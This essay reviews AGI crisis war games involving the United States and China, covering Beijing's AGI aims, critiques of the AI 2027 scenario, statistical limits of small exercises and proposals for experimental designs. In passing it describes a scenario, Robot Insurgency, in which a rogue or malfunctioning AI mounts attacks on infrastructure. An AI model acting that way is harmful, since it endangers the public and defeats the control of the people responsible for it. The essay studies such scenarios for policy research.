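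This is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead, but weaker evidence about AGI, partly because Johnson often has to infer the leadership's aims. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, and he describes Xi's 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which could describe an ordinary chatbot. In 2023 a national competition under that name in the city of Wuhu attracted more than 300 project teams, and winners that set up in the province could receive subsidies. The competition looks more like a local government trying to attract businesses than a state racing to build a decisive weapon.

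Johnson argues more broadly that Beijing doesn't have to choose between widespread use of AI and research, since use pays for the research and the research improves the products. But a government that treats the two as equally important might behave very differently in a crisis from one that would sacrifice everything else to finish first.

Other specialists think AGI is a much lower priority for China. Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and were not trying to achieve AGI. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. They could turn instead to embodied AI, in which robots and self-driving cars learn from the physical world. American Affairs notes that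 China's latest five-year plan mentions embodied AI, which many of its supporters consider a better route to AGI than ever larger language models. According to the journal, the most influential Chinese view may be a plainer one that treats AI much like electricity.

Exercises in which the Chinese breakthrough is always a giant language model leave out robotics, a route that Chinese planners take seriously. American intelligence agencies watching data centres could miss an advance made in a robot factory.

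In an article for Brookings, Chan describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, but names two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Johnson quotes Wu calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text, which it considers a prerequisite for AGI. However, Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", a more modest goal than a system that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

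Jacob Stokes's August report for CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", and might never do so. This account fits the evidence better than either a secret all-out race or complete indifference. The two most sceptical accounts are also quickly becoming outdated. Chan testified in April, days after Claude Mythos Preview's first success on a simulated network, and The Wire China's article is from the previous year. Chinese leaders have since seen American models break into well-defended networks, and they may have changed their minds.

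Even then, China's leaders might not see a lasting first-mover advantage. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the American belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently. Graylin spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China. If experienced people in the United States doubt the premise, a game designer shouldn't assume that the whole Politburo accepts it.

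The evidence players receive during a game may not settle the matter either. Suppose American analysts think Beijing is equally likely to be racing for AGI or mainly trying to spread AI through its economy. Satellite images then show an enormous new data centre. A government racing for AGI might build one 90% of the time, and a government focused on spreading AI might build one 70% of the time, since factories and hospitals need computing power too. The chance that Beijing is racing would then rise only from 50% to 56%. A sudden ban on publishing the weights of Chinese models might be more informative, since free models help AI spread. But Beijing could also order a ban because it feared misuse.

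### How Washington looks from Beijing

A realistic Chinese player also needs to see the United States as China does, a view American players seldom get. In Two Moonshots, news that China will spend $200 billion on AGI within 12 months prompts the president's advisers to meet. According to Chan's article, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for this year, more than three times as much. A Chinese group could hold the same emergency meeting in response to those announcements, without any invented intelligence.

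Chinese scholars often see American policy as containment. Xiao Qian writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees chip controls, investment screening and the official goal of "winning the AI race" as efforts to hold back its AI, preserve American dominance and deny it a legitimate right to progress. Someone playing China with that view would probably distrust an offer to share safety research that arrived in the same week as new chip controls.

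Chinese analysts can also read too much into documents. In a China-US Focus essay on the two countries' paths to AGI, Lu Chuanying presents a 2019 executive order on AI, a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure and four orders from July 2025 as part of an American strategy for leadership in AGI. The title of the 2019 order mentions only artificial intelligence. Johnson similarly finds AGI in Chinese policies that don't always use the word. Yet Dean Ball said that most people in the Trump administration thought runaway self-improvement was overblown. Each government could therefore believe that the other was racing toward AGI when neither had fully decided to pursue it.

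Stokes's own report had a hostile reception in China. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify action against a Chinese AGI project. His options included diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had built an AGI. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) responded with *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline accuses an American think tank of proposing to attack Chinese data centres and calls this utterly reckless.

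The headline goes further than CNAS's published recommendation to hold an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI. Guancha tells its readers that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argues that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that striking a data centre over what China might do with it would risk a war between nuclear powers. Chinese officials are likely to read any published game about stopping China, and may take it for a plan.

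### The Chinese leader in AI 2027

One critic in an online discussion of AI 2027 thought the Chinese leader's decisions, such as nationalising AI research, lacked motives and that he reasoned like one of the story's authors, which amounts to a charge of mirror imaging. The critic doubted that Chinese leaders would even notice a modest American lead in algorithms, let alone nationalise an industry because of it.

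The critic also objected that the scenario never explains why Chinese companies publish their models now, so it gives no reason for them to stop. Free models near the frontier can reduce the profits that investors expect from American companies. If AI is most useful in combination with factories, spreading it everywhere benefits the country with the most factories. Publishing models also lets Beijing present itself as generous while Washington restricts exports.

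Kokotajlo replied that he had a light form of nationalisation in mind, in which companies would share models and research secrets. He accepted that China might go on publishing its models indefinitely, at least while it was behind, but thought its incentives would change if it believed it was winning. DeepCent stays behind OpenBrain in both endings, so by Kokotajlo's own reasoning China might have kept publishing. American researchers could then have examined its models for signs of misalignment, and smaller countries would have had strong AI without choosing a side. The scenario's two-country race therefore depends on China's decision to stop publishing, which the critic found unexplained.

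Kokotajlo has defended the theft more firmly. He told 80,000 Hours, a podcast about careers and global problems, that it was "quite plausible" and that industrial espionage of this kind happens all the time. His claim doesn't depend on any belief about the Chinese character. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal a Chinese AGI, so theft is better understood as a temptation for whichever country is behind. A scenario in which only China steals would still give readers a caricature of China.

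Specialists on Chinese AI have criticised a related scenario in more detail. An Anthropic essay describes two possible outcomes for 2028: the United States has a commanding lead, or the two countries are roughly level. It describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and recommends tighter enforcement of chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven of the essay's assumptions. The first is that AI will transform the world within two years, so only decisions made in that period can affect the contest. Ding points out that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier predicted this transformation for 2026 or 2027.

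A delay of a year or two is weak evidence against the forecast now that AI progress has accelerated. The objection is still a useful warning about stories with deadlines, because a Chinese government with a ten-year industrial plan may not share the deadline. A player who represents Beijing and has to act before 2028 will look desperate even if the real government would be patient.

Many of the Chinese-language articles, videos and posts that appeared in the first days after AI 2027 was published left out DeepCent and the race with the United States, and concentrated on the technical forecast. They provide little evidence about whether Chinese readers recognised their own leaders in the scenario.

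### Exercises with Chinese partners

There appears to be no published account of an AGI crisis exercise run by a Chinese institution, either alone or with a foreign partner. Chinese officials may have held some in private, as the White House did. Confidentiality also protects participants in unofficial talks. When American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, participants asked DefenseScoop (2024) not to publish anything until the meeting was over.

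The closest public substitute is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, which had held 14 rounds by June. *From Geneva* (2026), written by the American hosts at Brookings, attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and says that both governments recognise AI could cause unintended escalation. Like an exercise, the dialogue lets participants explore a subject before their governments have settled positions on it.

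One Tsinghua scholar considers a sweeping agreement between the two countries unrealistic and suggests narrower steps, including "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. Americans and Chinese would play together in a joint exercise, while in a parallel one the two countries would run the same scenario separately and then compare results.

Robot Insurgency would suit a parallel exercise. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, which is the problem RAND's players faced in turn 1. If Chinese groups were given the same unexplained attack and were as ready to pre-empt American moves as the Americans were to pre-empt Chinese ones, both governments would learn how a shared accident could become a confrontation. Neither would have to reveal its military plans, but each would have to trust the other to report its results honestly.

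### Ways to put a better China in the game

Chinese players would know things that a briefing leaves out, such as which ministry would insist on being consulted. But a Chinese graduate student in London may not think like a member of the Politburo, and a scholar from a state university may feel obliged to repeat the official position, especially if someone is taking notes. Those who attend unofficial dialogues may also be more worried about AI than their leaders are, so a game full of them could make cooperation look too easy. With Chinese players present, American officials might be less frank about gaps in their own defences, which are most of what RAND wants to learn about.

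China specialists are easier to recruit, but one specialist can't settle what Beijing wants. Johnson and Chan have both studied Chinese AI policy closely, yet Johnson would presumably play a China that fights harder for AGI than Chan's would. An organiser who invited only one of them would therefore influence how the crisis unfolds.

A doctrine-trained AI such as Red Kraken makes this choice harder to see, because the choice is built into the training material. Public documents show what the party wants its officials and foreign readers to hear. They are a better guide to how Chinese forces attack ports than to what Xi would do after learning that an American company had built an AGI, a situation no doctrine covers. The AI could help a specialist check whether a move resembled past Chinese operations, as long as the specialist could overrule it.

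Organisers can deal with the disagreement more openly by running the game with several versions of China. The AI Futures Project has already altered the game's Chinese government once, in "Optimal China". Organisers could prepare four briefs for the Chinese team, perhaps one for each of Stokes's lenses, each written by specialists who hold that view. The American players would know that the four briefs existed but not which one the Chinese team had received. If they ordered a cyberattack against all four Chinas, the differences between the briefs had hardly affected their decision. If they attacked only the China that was racing, the organisers could ask them how they had recognised it.

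Running each of the four versions five times would take about 520 hours of players' time if each run had 13 players and lasted two hours. A Chinese team would require more resources, but half of RAND's usual players could take that side. These players would still be mostly American, so each brief would need to explain what the Chinese leaders wanted and what they feared from Washington, but leave the players free to decide how far to go.

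## What can be inferred from these exercises

Organisers might conclude from an exercise that a problem exists, that people reason about it in a certain way, that a move causes a result, or that an outcome is likely. An exercise can provide good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost none for another.

A single run of an exercise can reveal a problem. In Robot Insurgency, the president's advisers wanted to know which infrastructure to protect first but had only a general list of sectors. That lack of priorities exists whether or not an AI ever goes rogue, and officials can confirm it without running the game again.

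A conclusion about how people reason needs several groups and a record of their arguments, and Two Moonshots provides both. It found that players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which is believable partly because the players explained their reasoning. An official can expect to hear that argument in a real meeting, but the six runs are a poor guide to how many colleagues would make it.

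To conclude that a move caused a result, organisers have to compare groups that differed only in that move. The published results of the main AGI exercises include no such comparison. Kwa's two games, one with a worried Washington and one with a worried Beijing, come closest, but each was played only once.

The likelihood of an outcome is the hardest thing to infer from these exercises, because they start with the crisis already under way. Suppose a fifth of runs end in war, and real crises would end in war as often. The overall chance of such a war would then be 10% if the crisis has a 50% chance of occurring, but 1% if it has a 5% chance. Running an exercise more times doesn't help estimate the chance of a crisis, and it helps estimate the chance that a crisis leads to war only if the players behave as real leaders would.

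### How much six runs out of six can prove

A scenario that ends the same way in every run could still end differently. If a different ending had a 39% chance in each run, it would still not occur in six runs about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Six identical results therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 39% for a different ending. For *n* identical results, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

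| Identical results | Highest rate at which something else could still happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1 of 1** | 95% | The pause led by Washington in an AI Futures Project game |
| **4 of 4** | 53% | Robot Insurgency groups wanting China's cooperation |
| **6 of 6** | 39% | Anything common to all the runs of Two Moonshots |
| **43 of 43** | 7% | No Intelligence Rising team delaying deployment for safety, if every game had offered the choice |

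These figures are best cases, because the formula treats each run as an independent random sample of the people who might face the crisis. The same three people ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising and shared lessons, so the last row is too optimistic.

Comparing policies takes many more runs, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. If one policy calms a crisis 50% of the time and another 70%, researchers would need about 90 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the usual size of RAND's exercises, those 180 runs would take about 4,700 player hours, more than three times as many as RAND's first 52 runs took. Even then, a Day After exercise would show only which policy the groups preferred.

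Counting players instead of runs doesn't help. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, but a former deputy secretary who speaks early can sway a whole table, and everyone in the room hears the same answers from the same expert. Statisticians measure this similarity with ρ, which is 0 if people in one room agree no more than strangers do and 1 if a room always agrees. With *m* people in each room, *N* players count as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 50 players count as about 11, and if ρ is 1, they count as four.

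Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) avoided this mistake in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, their study of a game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The game had 580 players, but they compared the decisions of 115 teams.

### Where distortions come from

Players' backgrounds affect what they do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that people with technical training in AI often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business tended to emphasise governance and markets. Groups usually heard about Intelligence Rising by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, eight online and one in Asia. A storyline that recurs across games may therefore be typical only of people who sign up for a game about AI risk.

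The organisers' aims also affect what can be inferred from a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that Intelligence Rising is meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. These aims conflict when designers choose how fast AI improves in the game, and the designers of Intelligence Rising chose a faster pace than they actually expected. Rachel Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, discusses the same conflict in nuclear games. A teacher who wants students to worry more about escalation may design a very different game from a researcher who wants to know whether cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely. Referees may also steer the story towards the outcomes they want.

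Players in these exercises risk nothing worse than losing a game, and that was true of the Intelligence Rising teams that refused to delay an unsafe system. Tecott, who was at the US Naval War College, thinks it is a leap to conclude that players behave as policymakers would if they faced the destruction of cities. The error could go in either direction, since a player may start a war out of curiosity or make a concession that would lose a real president an election.

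An exercise that represents only one side supports conclusions only about that side. All four groups in Robot Insurgency thought a back channel to Beijing would help, but a Chinese group might have suspected that an American call that week was a trick. Adding a Chinese team solves only part of the problem if its players portray Beijing inaccurately.

Finally, an exercise's reported findings depend on what people select and remember. The RAND analysts who watched Robot Insurgency reviewed written notes and picked out the judgements they considered most critical. Other analysts might have picked different ones. Memory is less reliable than notes. Suppose 10 of 43 games ended in war, and a facilitator remembers 90% of those but only 45% of the others. The facilitator would remember nine wars among about 24 games, and would honestly report that about 38% ended in war, when the true share was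 23%.

### The case for games as research

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend war games for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. Their main argument is that games have more ecological validity than questionnaires, meaning that participants behave more as they would in the real world. A game absorbs people more and makes them argue with one another, as a president's advisers do. It can also use experienced officials and make them deal with the consequences of their decisions.

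The case for using games, even flawed ones, applies well to AGI crises because there are no past cases to study. The alternative is often one analyst's opinion, and a dozen people with different jobs will raise objections that the analyst missed. RAND's format lacks one advantage of games, though, because its players face the same second turn whatever they advise.

The economist Thomas Schelling ran games for American officials during the Cold War. Schneider and colleagues report his recollection that participants came to see the game as either real or something that could be real. This weakens the objection about stakes but doesn't remove it, because people can forget that they are playing and still not feel what a president would feel.

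Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think games are better at explaining outcomes than predicting them. Tecott, who reviewed their article, thinks this understates the predictive value of games. She argues that researchers who learn what causes a behaviour should be better able to estimate when it will occur, so a well-designed game played by many groups should improve probabilistic forecasts. She is right about conditional forecasts, such as "officials who trust their own cyber weapon are more likely to use it". An overall forecast of war over AGI would also require an estimate of how likely the crisis is, but the game's designer assumes that it happens.

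RAND's reports on its AGI exercises cite Edward Parson's *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996) for the idea that games help when nobody yet knows which factors matter. But Parson considered complex games a poor way to run experiments, because organisers can rarely repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubted that they were a good way to teach decision-makers about a policy problem, since that works only if the designers' view of the problem is true, important and not outweighed by things the players understand better. Intelligence Rising depends on its designers' view meeting these conditions when it teaches players how an AI race unfolds.

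Parson thought games were most valuable when they helped people think of something new, and he considered a critical discussion afterwards essential. Players should be free to say that the problem was unrealistic or that a strategy would fail in their own department. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their advice at the end, but a two-hour session with two turns leaves little time to criticize the scenario itself. Parson also hoped that games could combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge, which few had tried by 1996. AGI exercises may be a good place to try this, because few people understand both model training and treaty negotiation.

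### What past games foresaw and missed

PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), from Stanford's Hoover Institution, credits the US Navy's war games between the world wars with a pivotal part in its success in the Pacific. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said that nothing in the war had surprised the players except the kamikaze attacks near its end. The Navy had played out that war in many versions over about two decades. No AGI exercise has been run for nearly as long or in nearly as many versions.

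Cold War games offer both evidence of restraint and warnings. When Schelling ran games about Berlin in 1961, the players found it surprisingly hard to start a war, and the real crisis over the city also passed without one. Pauly, who recommends games as research, studied declassified records of games played by American strategists and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Pentagon ran two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, about bombing North Vietnam. In the games, the bombing failed to make Hanoi give in, and the United States became more deeply involved in the conflict. The government started bombing the following year anyway, with much the same result.

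In a more recent case, the game designer Volko Ruhnke describes a game by his colleague Mouat about a crisis in Korea. China, the two Koreas and Japan kept returning to stability in the game, even though no lives were at risk. Ruhnke recognised the same pattern beneath the North Korean provocations and White House bluster of the real crisis over the following months.

Games that turned out right are easier to remember, however. The Pentagon ran many games in the 1960s, and people still discuss Sigma because the Vietnam War went as badly as the games did. Governments also choose which records to declassify. To judge how well games foresee events, historians would need every game from a period, including those that warned of things that never happened. RAND's 1995 exercise, for example, included severe network attacks on the United States around 2000, which did not happen.

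The AI games have a short track record. Intelligence Rising was surprisingly accurate about the pace of progress, but its designers did not specifically anticipate the explosion of interest in ChatGPT. They also note that the game does not represent firms that promote open models, such as Mistral and Meta, well. The White House exercises omitted the possibility that the US would loosen its own chip controls. When a game has a fixed set of actors and policies, players are unlikely to discover that an actor it leaves out, or a reversal of domestic policy, will matter most.

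### An exercise designed as an experiment

Schneider and colleagues show how organisers could avoid several of these problems. Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong "Other State". The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four versions of the game. In one version, the team had a cyber weapon that would probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system. In another, the team learned that the enemy had a cyber weapon that could disable theirs. In the third, both were true, and in the fourth, neither was. The versions were otherwise identical.

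Teams wrote a response plan and chose from 16 possible actions, and each player filled in a survey about the reasons for these choices. Nobody played the enemy or judged the results, which made the plans easy to compare.

| Second, more violent scenario | Share of teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| **Had the cyber weapon, own system safe** | 21% |
| **Had the cyber weapon, own system vulnerable** | 11% |
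| **No cyber weapon, own system vulnerable** | 0% |
| **Neither** | 0% |

When surveyed about the milder scenario, most players on teams with only the vulnerability said it had made them more cautious with nuclear weapons. Many strategists would have expected these teams to strike early, for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. Teams' overconfidence in their own cyber weapon seems to have been more dangerous. The vulnerability created a different risk, because some teams responded by handing launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems.

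If the researchers divided the teams evenly, 21% and 11% are about six teams and three, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without the weapon is much less likely to be chance. All nine teams that used nuclear weapons had it, and the probability of that would be about 1 in 500 if the weapon made no difference. The researchers deliberately made the weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, so the percentages don't estimate what a real cabinet would do.

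An AGI exercise could use the same method to study preventive attacks. Every group would read the same intelligence about a Chinese laboratory close to AGI. Organisers would also tell some groups, chosen at random, that the United States had a covert cyberattack ready that would probably halt the laboratory's work for months. If those groups called the laboratory an urgent threat more often than the others, having the cyberattack available would have changed their view of the danger.

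Sixty groups of five, playing for two hours each, would take 600 player hours, less than half of what RAND's first 52 runs took. With 30 groups in each condition, researchers would probably detect a difference between rates of 30% and 65% but miss a difference of ten percentage points. Smaller groups would be less like a full cabinet meeting, but that seems worthwhile for more independent results.

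Before the first run, the organisers should publish their prediction, the number of groups and the answers that will count as support for an attack. Otherwise they can search dozens of answers afterwards and report the largest difference. If they test for differences in 20 answers that the weapon doesn't affect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. They should also save every group's answers before analysing them and publish the full set, with names removed, including runs that went badly.

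The experiment would leave out China's response. Organisers could add it without losing the comparison by giving the most common American plan to several Chinese teams, all starting from the same news. A free-form game could then explore how a longer exchange might develop.

*Play to Prevent*, published by the European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on nuclear risk, urges governments and funders to expand experimental games about AI while the games can still shape policy. The same money could pay for AGI exercises, though an experiment that runs 60 groups through one scenario will be harder to sell to funders than a single vivid session with a former minister.

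### How results reach policy

Games influence policy because they feel like experience. According to PolicyEd, senior officials often rely on lessons from games they played themselves, and can find the results more persuasive than a computer model. Some American politicians, including the former congressman Mike Gallagher, have argued that war games should be a standard part of how Congress legislates and sets budgets. PolicyEd also reports that some organisations have changed a game's rules to get a different outcome, or leaked results that helped their cause.

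An exercise can influence policy even when its findings are weak and honestly reported. Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI held a one-day exercise in 2025. CIGI calls the findings preliminary, but recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios, citing their increasing plausibility and potentially short timelines. That may be good advice, but a day of discussion can't show that the scenarios have become more plausible, because the evidence for that has to come from AI research.

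Sullivan's White House exercises might have taught officials more, since several departments took part, but outsiders cannot judge them while they remain secret. In the CSIS exercise with Red Kraken, the players were members of Congress, who could vote on the defences they had just seen fail. They may remember the failure but forget that the rules favoured the attacker.

CNAS proposes an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It could help show when by revealing what evidence officials would demand, who would have to approve an attack and which agencies would object. But CNAS warns that AGI may arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. If so, starting the exercise with a clear announcement that China is on the verge of AGI would remove the hardest part of the decision. Organisers could instead give some groups a clear signal and others an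 ambiguous one, then compare how many were ready to act.

"How" is a question about causes, which American officials can't answer by choosing an option when nobody plays Beijing.

Even the proposal has lost detail as others have reported it. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-written entry *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the CNAS report as a suggestion to attack, much as Guancha's headline did.

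The exercise's results could lose detail in the same way. If five of six groups approved a strike, a briefing might say that officials overwhelmingly supported one. But with only six runs, the share of such groups that would refuse could be as high as 58%, at the same 95% confidence level.
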